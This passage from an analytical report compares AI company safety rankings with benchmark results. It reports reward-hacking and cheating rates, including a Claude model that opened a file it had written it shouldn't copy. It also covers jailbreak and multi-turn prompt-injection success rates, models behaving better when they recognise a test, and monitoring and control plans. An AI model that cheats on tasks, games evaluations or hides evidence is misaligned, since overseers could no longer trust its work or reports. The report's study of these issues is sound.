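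The indicators and the way the researchers gathered information also changed. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. The six companies that didn't write reports averaged 25 points, and the seven that did averaged 54. Some of the gap arises because a company can disclose information in its report that it has never published elsewhere. Mistral's score may therefore have fallen partly because it didn't write a report, even if it published as much elsewhere as before.

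The missing report is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report in 2025 but lost only 5 points, while Mistral lost 37. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic helped the researchers correct its initial scores, and Mistral apparently did not.

### Whether raters should reward or penalise open weights

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because whether a rater should reward open weights depends on what the model can do. If a model can't help much with serious harm, it matters little that the developer can't recall it, and outsiders still benefit from being able to study it, so a rater would have good reason to reward its release. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's inability to withdraw it matters far more than the benefits to researchers. A rating that applied the same bonus or penalty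 to every open-weight release would therefore misjudge some of them.

A rater could instead neither add nor deduct points for openness, and expect more thorough tests before an open release. FLI already has an indicator that could serve this purpose. It assesses how hard a company tried to bring out a model's hidden abilities, and it lists fine-tuning among the methods. Fine-tuning matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

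This approach would not currently help Mistral. FLI found no tests of Large 3's dangerous capabilities, so its reviewers couldn't tell whether the model was safe to release openly.

European law may push Mistral to do more testing. Unlike Meta, Mistral has fully signed the EU's Code of Practice, although it had the lowest FMTI score of any company that did so. Under the Code, companies should match their tests of models that pose systemic risks to the abilities of people who might misuse them, and the Code too mentions fine-tuning. According to Wan and colleagues, penalties under the AI Act take effect in August 2026, but the Act requires developers to disclose little to the public. Mistral could therefore run thorough tests, satisfy the EU's regulators and still get an F from FLI for Risk Assessment.

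## IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies that only some rankings cover

The four rankings together cover 20 companies, but only five appear in all four. Eleven are missing from FLI's index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Magic, Microsoft, Midjourney, Naver, Nvidia and Writer. A rater's rule for choosing companies can change both a company's rank and how closely two rankings seem to agree.

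### How the raters choose companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mainly selects companies whose models are, or once were, among the most capable and that still invest in new ones. It judged capability partly by the 11 April 2026 leaderboard from Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company continues to invest in advanced research. Mistral met the requirement for a European company. These two came eighth and ninth out of nine. Without them, xAI would be last and have the only F, so FLI's finding that one company failed in each of three regions depends partly on its selection rule.

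Stelling and colleagues score only companies that kept their promise from the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. This favors companies that broke the promise, because they get no score instead of a low one. The six named in the study are Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, published a framework and came last with 8%. Counting the six as zeros would have lowered the median from 18% to 13.5%.

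Seven developers reported on themselves for the FMTI. Wan and colleagues also scored six others that they considered too important to leave out: Anthropic and xAI for their technical position, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image models, and Mistral for Europe. The team contacted ten more companies that it did not score. Z.ai and Stability AI did not reply, and most of the rest, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, but that is hard to accept because the index's top three all sell mainly to businesses.

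Some of these companies probably avoided a low score by declining. If the ten missing companies had averaged 25 points, like the six that the team scored without a report, the index's average would have been about 34 instead of 41.

### How the choice of companies affects agreement

Adding or removing one or two companies changes several of the correlations given earlier.

| Rankings compared | Change to the list | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
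|---|---|---|---|
| FLI (July 2026) and FMTI | Remove DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | Add Microsoft | 0.7 | about 0.8 |
| SaferAI and FMTI | Add Amazon | 0.7 | 0.54 |

DeepSeek alone accounts for half of the squared differences between FLI and the FMTI. Microsoft raises the coefficient between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch because both put it in the bottom two of the six companies they share. Amazon lowers the coefficient between SaferAI and the FMTI because SaferAI ranks it fifth of their six shared companies, while the FMTI ranks it third, above OpenAI and Meta. Adding either company leaves the raters' scores unchanged, so with lists this short, the coefficient partly depends on which companies the two raters happen to share.

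Anthropic's first place also depends on which companies are ranked. It ranks first among the nine companies FLI rates but fourth in the FMTI, behind three companies that FLI does not rate.

### Safety frameworks from companies outside FLI's list

Seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study come from companies that FLI leaves out. The table shows their scores and, in the last column, how many of nine common elements METR found in each framework. These elements include capability thresholds and conditions for halting development.

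| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | METR's elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 8 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 5 |
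| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 4 |

All seven score well below Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) overall, but some are close to Google DeepMind (20%) or ahead of it. G42 scores higher, and Microsoft and Amazon are only two points behind. Google DeepMind scores 11% for governance, lower than every company in the table except Magic and Cohere. Microsoft and Amazon would both overtake it if governance counted for 40% of the total and the other three dimensions for 20% each.

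SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42 may have known what the criteria would reward. The framework covers only biological threats and cyberattacks, but G42, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to score above 10% for explaining why they had left other risks out.

Companies whose frameworks contain more of METR's nine elements generally get higher scores from SaferAI. The six with all nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft) have the six highest scores. Amazon, which lacks only conditions for halting development, is tied for sixth. METR records only whether each element is present, so SaferAI's lowest scores probably reflect missing sections as well as vague wording.

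Microsoft does far worse at AI Lab Watch, where Stein-Perlman gave it 3% in July 2025, compared with 21% for Google DeepMind. Microsoft scored 15% for safety research and 2% or less in every other category. As with Meta, SaferAI gave much more credit for a framework that contains the expected commitments than did a rater who also looked for evidence of the safety work itself.

Amazon's results have also varied. An earlier rapid review by LCFI, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, scored Amazon's safety policy at 58%. The reviewers praised the physical security of its data centres and marked it down for not committing to outside audits. SaferAI later gave Amazon 18%, but the two scales differ too much for the lower score to mean that Amazon's policies got worse.

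### What IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed

IBM's score of 95 points is the highest in the FMTI's history. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, well ahead of Anthropic, which came fourth with 46. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the scored models were IBM's Granite 3.3, Writer's Palmyra X5 and AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6.

IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, and it satisfied six indicators that no other company did. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and the only one to release code for training and running its model.

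Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost. IBM estimated about $10 million for an eight-billion-parameter version of Granite 3, made up of $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for early experiments, the main training run and later training. Writer put its cost at $7–8 million, mostly for computing power. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these.

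Amazon is sixth with a score of 39, in the middle of the index like the other Frontier Model Forum members with scores. Microsoft is also a member but has no score. On average, the members scored considerably lower than other companies on what goes into a model and slightly higher on its distribution and use. Wan and colleagues think this is because large companies guard their methods more closely and have more resources for writing policies.

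### Why the most transparent company need not be the safest

Most of the FMTI's indicators have little to do with safety. Ten cover a model's risks and the safeguards against them, and ranking companies on those ten alone gives a rather different order.

| Company | FMTI total | Points for risks and safeguards, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
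| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |

Writer ranks second overall but behind Anthropic, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Amazon on these ten indicators. Its high overall rank comes from disclosures on topics such as computing power and customers.

IBM still leads, but even these points are awarded for disclosure. IBM earned one of them by publishing test scores in seven areas: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, but IBM could have earned the same point with much worse scores. None of the seven areas is specifically about cyberattacks or loss of control, which are central to FLI's assessment.

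Under FLI's method, a company with an A+ for Information Sharing and zero in the other five domains would score 0.72 overall on transparency alone, between xAI and Alibaba. SaferAI could not score IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs because none of them is among the twelve companies with published frameworks.

These low or missing results would not necessarily mean that IBM is careless. If a small model can't give substantial help with a biological weapon, expensive trials would reveal little. A bank that builds a service on Granite has more reason to worry about leaked customer data or biased decisions. IBM advertises to these buyers by warning about models that were trained on pirated data or produce biased output.

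Cohere has built its framework on a similar view. The framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems acting or replicating on their own, because it considers research on the likelihood of these risks too immature. METR notes that Nvidia's framework also emphasises risks specific to particular uses. SaferAI's criteria are about catastrophic risks, so companies get little credit for addressing use-specific ones.

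The argument justifies only part of Cohere's low score. Cohere also got 7% for governance, which covers matters such as who is responsible for a risk and who audits the work. A company can settle those questions however capable its models are. FLI's omission of a company is also not a good reason to ignore it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an open Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions in one set of tests.

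### Whether larger companies could disclose as much

IBM's score still helps in judging the larger companies because it is evidence of how much a developer can publish and stay in business. Wan and colleagues found that scores for most topics varied greatly between companies, and they conclude that transparency is largely a company's own choice. Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that once one company has made a commitment in its framework, others will find it harder to call that commitment impractical.

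Google told the FMTI team that it withholds details of its computing power and model architecture because they could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models, and details of its training data because they could help people tamper with the data. These reasons are stronger for Google than for IBM, since competitors would probably learn much more from the design of Gemini than from that of a $10 million model. Copyright lawsuits also give large developers a reason to say little about their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

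But these reasons don't explain everything the larger companies withhold. Google also said the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects, yet IBM and Writer both reported the energy and water they used in training. Some companies fear that describing their security would weaken it, but eight of the 13, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model weights from theft.

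IBM's example is most worth following on risk tests. It was the only company to publish the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its tests, so they can check its results without trusting the company. A frontier developer could publish the prompts from its tests for discrimination or leaks of personal data, as IBM has done, though it could not safely publish every prompt from a test on biological weapons.

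## Whether tests of the models give the same order

Safety tests of the models mostly support the rough order of the practice rankings, with Anthropic and OpenAI doing well and xAI doing badly. Google's place is much less certain because its models differ so much that the choice of model can move the company from third place to last.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 (Gray Swan, 2026). The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia, and its site has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The benchmarks cover different sets of models. For example, 54 models are covered for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 for reward hacking.

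Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without achieving the task's purpose, for example by finding the answer key. Gray Swan gives ordinary tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools to do multi-step work, and reports how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the agent obey them.

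The table gives some of the results on both hazards, where lower is better. They come from the tracker, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

| Reward hacking | Rate | Prompt injection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
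| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | | |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | | |

Google has the best model on prompt injection and the worst on reward hacking, so no single rank describes the company well. But these are different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and Google's faster, cheaper line, so its high reward-hacking rate doesn't show that Argon cheats. The rates of Google's three models in the reward-hacking column span 55 points, more than the 50 points between OpenAI's best model and Grok.

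OpenAI's model did better than Google's in tests on other hazards. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

The two columns also use different units, so Nemotron's 94.3% isn't comparable with Flash's 62.8%. UA.News describes the prompt-injection figure as the probability of a compromise across 15 attacks. If this means that at least one of the 15 succeeds, and each attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.943, which makes p about 17% for Nemotron. For Argon, p would be less than 0.2%. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, but its rate there was 11.4% per attempt. The hardest to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, had a rate of 0.3% per attempt.

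### The correlation with FLI's order

To compare companies, we need a rule for choosing one model from each. The calculation below takes the newest model for which a reward-hacking result has appeared: GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 for Anthropic, Gemini 4 Neon for Google and Grok 4.7 for xAI. It can also include Z.ai, because UA.News lists an open-weight model from Z.ai among the worst performers, though with a lower rate than Grok's. The five companies then have these places:

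| Company | FLI, July 2026 | Reward hacking | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders agree with FLI's at least that well, so agreement this close would be unlikely by chance.

However, the result depends heavily on which model represents each company. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google, the company drops to last place and the coefficient falls to 0.6. About one in six random orders would agree with FLI's that well. A different choice for OpenAI or Anthropic could also matter. Gray Swan's press release lists cheating rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, so at least one of them apparently cheated slightly more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

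It is reasonable to judge what a company can now achieve by its newest model, but a business that still runs Gemini 3.8 Flash would care much more about the 62.8%.

### Tests by other groups

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested one leading model from each of four companies in July 2026 and reported the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The researchers combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 448 on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. On the other two models, the search cost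 over $14,200 without success.

Cisco tested 15 closed models with two kinds of attack, as reported in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The attacker either sends one harmful request (single-turn) or responds to refusals by rephrasing the request, adding context or gradually asking for more (multi-turn). SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

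The table compares these results with FLI's order for the same four companies. The reward-hacking row uses the newest models, as before.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 50.9% | 0.8 |
| FAR.AI, universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 0 | 249 | 448 | 0.95 |
| Cisco, single-turn attacks | 3.6% | 2.7% | 18.1% | 34.1% | 0.8 |
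| Cisco, multi-turn attacks | 16.2% | 24.7% | 73.3% | 88.3% | 1.0 |

With only four companies, one in six random orders would give a coefficient of at least 0.8, so each coefficient is weak evidence on its own. Three groups using different methods and different generations of models all place Google third and xAI last, which is more persuasive.

Even so, a setting can change the order. When Cisco switched on Grok's reasoning mode, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%, which would put xAI ahead of Google. Help Net Security reports that Cisco found no public benchmark or model card mentioning this kind of difference.

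The type of attack made a large difference to the results for Amazon, which FLI doesn't grade. Multi-turn attacks on its Nova 2 Lite succeeded about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of all 15 models, but its single-turn rate was relatively high. For Nova Micro, single-turn attacks succeeded 64.9% of the time and multi-turn attacks 30.9%.

### Disagreement between tests of cheating

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has its own test of reward hacking, CheatBench. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the test has ten categories of tasks, and in each the researchers leave a ready-made solution where the model can find it, without explicitly forbidding its use. In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra did best, trying to cheat 48.2% of the time, and Grok 4.6 did worst, at 81.5%.

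Anthropic ranked first once CAIS had tested Claude Opus 5.5. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek each had a rate of 75%, and Grok had 78%. OpenAI must come between Meta and Google, because IT Brew describes Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok as much more prone to cheating than their rivals. For these six companies, the correlation with FLI's order is about 0.7. The two orders differ most on Meta, which is fourth in FLI's and second in CAIS's.

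CheatBench and Gray Swan's benchmark rank different developers best and report very different cheating rates. CheatBench offers every model a tempting shortcut, while Gray Swan measures cheating on ordinary tasks. Cheating rates also vary with the kind of task. In CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of some game tasks but on 100% of tasks such as writing reports.

Other tests of cheating also give different results on whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the better-behaved models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI and two Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for the OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for Anthropic's. This is the reverse of Gray Swan's order. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 models from four companies, Claude Sonnet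 4.5 never cheated, and a DeepSeek-R1 model had the highest rate, 13.9%.

A developer can teach a model what counts as cheating, and even publish the rule, but the model may still break it. In one CheatBench run, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of designs by another agent. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

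### The benchmarks inside FLI's index

The Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain includes four sets of published test results: Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, and benchmarks from CAIS. If a reviewer weights the domain's nine indicators equally, these four make up about 7% of a company's overall score, so the institute's ranking is based almost entirely on companies' practices rather than on how their models test.

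The reviewers' grades for Current Harms often differ from their grades in the other five domains. The table compares each company's Current Harms grade with the average of its letter grades in those five.

| Company | Average of the other five domains | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.52 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.12 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.94 | C |
| Meta | 1.12 | D- |
| xAI | 0.54 | F |
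| Alibaba | 0.48 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.14 | F |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.73 for all nine companies but only 0.06 without the top three. For the other six, the rest of the index therefore gives almost no information about the grade for Current Harms. But this domain also counts product incidents and protections such as watermarking, so it isn't purely a test of behaviour.

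Alibaba is the clearest case of a developer whose models rate better than its safety documentation. The Future of Life Institute calls its benchmark performance "stronger-than-expected" and says it discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Yet Alibaba has no safety framework and got an F for Risk Assessment. It may do more safety work than it publishes, or the benchmarks may be easier to pass than the attacks that FAR.AI and Cisco tried. SC Media reports that Cisco's researchers named TrustLLM as one of several widely used benchmarks that rely on single-turn requests. A good TrustLLM score is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to an attacker who persists over several turns.

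xAI's Grok matched or beat Google's Gemini in all four of the same sets of results, but in the newer tests it did worse than Gemini against FAR.AI's jailbreaks and against both kinds of attack in Cisco's main results. Single-turn testing can't fully explain the difference, because Grok also did worse than Gemini in Cisco's single-turn test. The studies used different versions of both models and different requests, and either difference could have changed the order.

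### Test conditions and ordinary use

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic raises this problem on its Alignment Science Blog, where it also advises caution in comparing how often different models misbehave. Researchers often adjust a scenario until one model fails, so another model may look safer only because nobody has found the version that would make it fail. If the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests, the low rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI and Anthropic may partly reflect that skill. Readers can't tell from the published rates how large this effect is.

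Instructions can also change the results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, lowered this to 8.5%. But warnings made four models cheat more, so two evaluators with different instructions could rank the same models differently. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that telling one model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised its rate of reward hacking from 80% to 95%.

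Many tests also leave out protections in the finished product. A company can add filters that block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, or stop the model's answer before the user sees it. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a new Anthropic model in a browser 31.5% of the time before such safeguards engaged. OpenAI, Google and Meta published no comparable figure, so Anthropic could look worst on this hazard only because it disclosed more.

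A test without these protections may overstate the danger of a closed model, but it suits an open-weight model, which anyone can run without them. If Gray Swan tested Gemini with such protections and Nemotron without them, that could explain some of the gap between the two models on prompt injection. A business that uses Nemotron can add its own filters.

### Gray Swan's ties to developers

Gray Swan sells testing and protection to some of the companies whose models it ranks. Its page for model developers, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers private attacks on unreleased models and comparisons with competitors' models. A customer could use these services to fix weaknesses before Gray Swan publishes its results. The model might then be safer, or it might only be better at resisting Gray Swan's style of attack.

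Developers have also helped design some of Gray Swan's tests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a prompt-injection contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The government partners make it harder for a company to shape such a contest in its favour, but companies that take part can still learn which attacks to expect.

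Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia helped develop most of the benchmarks and still had the worst result on prompt injection, which supports this to some extent. On 2 December, however, Gray Swan added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which apparently uses Gray Swan's own technology. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the ordinary model is vulnerable and that its own version is safer. Anyone may reuse the published results, but outsiders can't check them by repeating the tests because the test questions are private.

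## Existential safety: the domain in which nearly every company fails

FLI's Existential Safety domain grades how well each company has prepared to control future, more capable systems, whereas tests such as Gray Swan's and Cisco's measure how current models behave. No company has received more than a D+ in this domain in the last three editions of the index.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
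|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| Z.ai | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Alibaba | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition. In the text of its 2026 report, the institute writes that no company exceeds a C- in this domain, but the highest grade in the report's table is a D+. The table is probably right, since the same grades appear beside the reviewers' comments on the domain. In early December 2026, the institute's website still listed the summer 2026 edition as its latest.

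### What the four indicators ask for

The company's strategy is the most demanding of the domain's four indicators. The Future of Life Institute looks for a research agenda that is "highly likely to solve" the problems of alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (stopping it from doing harm if it doesn't). A company should also state when it would halt development and how it will protect its models from state-backed attackers before those models become dangerous. It should explain how it would govern such a system once built, including how it would stop insiders from using the system to seize political power and how it would share the benefits if AI puts many people out of work.

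FLI's staff found no published strategy of this kind at any of the nine companies. They also found no quantitative safety plan, meaning a numerical limit on the risk that a company's alignment or control measures will fail. Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal strategy but has not made it public.

The second indicator covers how a company monitors the models its own staff use. FLI considers this important because internal use is usually the first time a very capable model works on long tasks that affect the outside world. Research on monitoring earns no credit on this indicator unless the company explains how it will apply it. The other two indicators cover the company's own safety research and its help for outside researchers.

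| Company | Safety research outputs, 2023 to May 2026 | Monitoring of internal use | Help for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs | Four-month fellowships, free model use |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | Will add safeguards if it judges the risk unacceptable | Fund of $5–15 million a year |
| OpenAI | 28 | A model reviews what internal coding agents write and do | $7.5 million for a British-run research fund, free model use |
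| Meta | 9 | Promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk | Early access for outside evaluators |
| Alibaba | 4 | No public plan | Open weights |
| Z.ai | 0 | No public plan, some measures described in FLI's survey | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No public plan | Open weights and copies saved during training |
| Mistral | 0 | No public plan | Open weights |
| xAI | 0 | No public plan | None found |

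The research counts start from AI Lab Watch's record, which FLI's staff extended to May 2026. They include work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm and exclude model cards and papers on hallucination. They are a weak measure of quality because an important paper adds no more to the total than a minor one.

### Why the leaders got a D or a D+

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand out from the other six companies for their research and their support for outsiders, but neither amounts to a strategy. The D+ is therefore not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has a partial plan for controlling superhuman AI.

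On FLI's grading scale for this domain, an F means "no credible strategy", a D means vague or incomplete plans, and a C means a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards. Every grade is defined by strategy, so a company with no strategy but 46 research outputs has no obvious place on the scale. The reviewers seem to have let the research partly make up for the missing strategy.

Google DeepMind could argue that it deserves a C. In April 2025 its safety team published a detailed report on how to prevent severe harm from AI about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults. The team proposed defending against a misaligned model with measures applied to the model itself and security measures in the system around it. Before deploying a model, the company would have to argue from evidence that the model couldn't cause severe harm, or that safeguards would catch it if it tried. This looks like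 a basic strategy, but FLI distinguishes between strategies declared by a company's leaders and proposals from its researchers, and a proposal does not commit Google to anything.

The research counts also don't explain why OpenAI finished ahead of Google DeepMind in 2026, since Google had published more and promised more money. Monitoring may explain it. OpenAI described a system that already reads its coding agents' full conversations, including their reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Google DeepMind said only that it would add such safeguards if a risk assessment showed they were needed.

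### Detection and prevention

One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A researcher might discover that a model is deceiving its developers, but somebody would still have to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants interpretability tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and the reviewer objected that this would still leave some problems undetected. The reviewer also thought that researchers who look only inside a model will miss dangers that depend on how people use it.

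The panel was equally doubtful about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, because that reasoning may not be what drives the model's behaviour. Another criticism concerned alignment itself. Some of the worst harm so far has come from chatbots that went along with suicidal users and models that helped with cyberattacks. In those cases the model arguably did what the user wanted too readily, so better obedience would not have helped.

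A check that comes before an action can prevent it, so the slogan about detection is too simple. OpenAI's framework lists possible safeguards for both detection and prevention, such as having monitoring software review logs afterwards and requiring a human to approve an agent's actions. Human approval would prevent harm as long as the human understood what the agent was doing. But OpenAI presents these measures as illustrations and does not commit to using all of them.

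Anthropic acknowledges a more serious problem in its framework, which is that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may become good at deception and hiding evidence. If so, Anthropic would be relying on its models to help check whether its models are safe. This concession gives some support to the reviewer who called the company's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

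Several reviewers also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, even though the two companies had the highest grades in the domain. FLI's definition of an F includes increasing the world's exposure to catastrophic risk. A reviewer who gave that criterion more weight than published research could reasonably have failed both companies, and the domain's ranking would then have been quite different.

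### Whether other raters found the same thing

In AI Lab Watch's planning category, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. He agreed with FLI that even the best companies were poorly prepared, but he ranked them differently. In July 2026, FLI had OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first and Google DeepMind third.

The two raters disagreed less when assessing the same period. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave OpenAI an F and Google DeepMind a D-, so both raters then ranked OpenAI last of the three. OpenAI's grade rose in the next two FLI editions, while Stein-Perlman stopped updating his site. OpenAI contributed to the British-run fund in February 2026, too late to explain the first rise. Two new reviewers joined FLI's panel before the December edition, which may have contributed to that rise.

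The raters also graded different things. Stein-Perlman scored safety research separately from planning, so OpenAI's papers could not raise its planning score, whereas FLI combines both in one grade. His 0% for OpenAI and FLI's D+ are compatible if OpenAI had some useful research but no plan.

SaferAI's results are weaker support. Its highest score in July 2025 was Anthropic's 35%, but it was grading how companies manage severe risks in general, and only part of that concerns loss of control. In SaferAI's later study, Anthropic scored 34%, which was 63% of what a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored, so Anthropic could have improved its score considerably by copying competitors. In Existential Safety, however, FLI found no strategy at any company that Anthropic could have copied.

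### What a reader learns when everyone fails

An absolute standard can be correct even if it doesn't separate the companies. FLI's grades don't help a business choose between Alibaba and Z.ai, which both received an F, but a legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary safety plans can learn from them that outside experts could not find a credible one.

Uniform failure could also mean that the standard is currently impossible to meet. An A requires quantitative safeguards, and Z.ai reasonably says that solutions in this field remain very uncertain. But this doesn't excuse the Fs, because FLI has asked for much less than an A requires. In July 2025 it urged every company to publish "a first concrete plan, however imperfect", and a year later it still found no explicit strategy at any of them.

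A third possibility is that companies have better plans than they publish. FLI can't tell an unpublished plan from a missing one, and Z.ai's internal strategy may be good. Still, it would be odd to give credit for a plan that no outsider can examine, especially when people outside the company would suffer most of the harm if it failed.

Small differences at the bottom of the scale mean very little. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute required grades from at least three reviewers in each domain. If three reviewers gave a company a D and one later raised it to a C, the average would rise from 1.0 to 1.33, enough for a D+. The improvement in Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades between December and July could be that small. In the July edition, the panel also criticised both companies for weakening their pledges to pause development.

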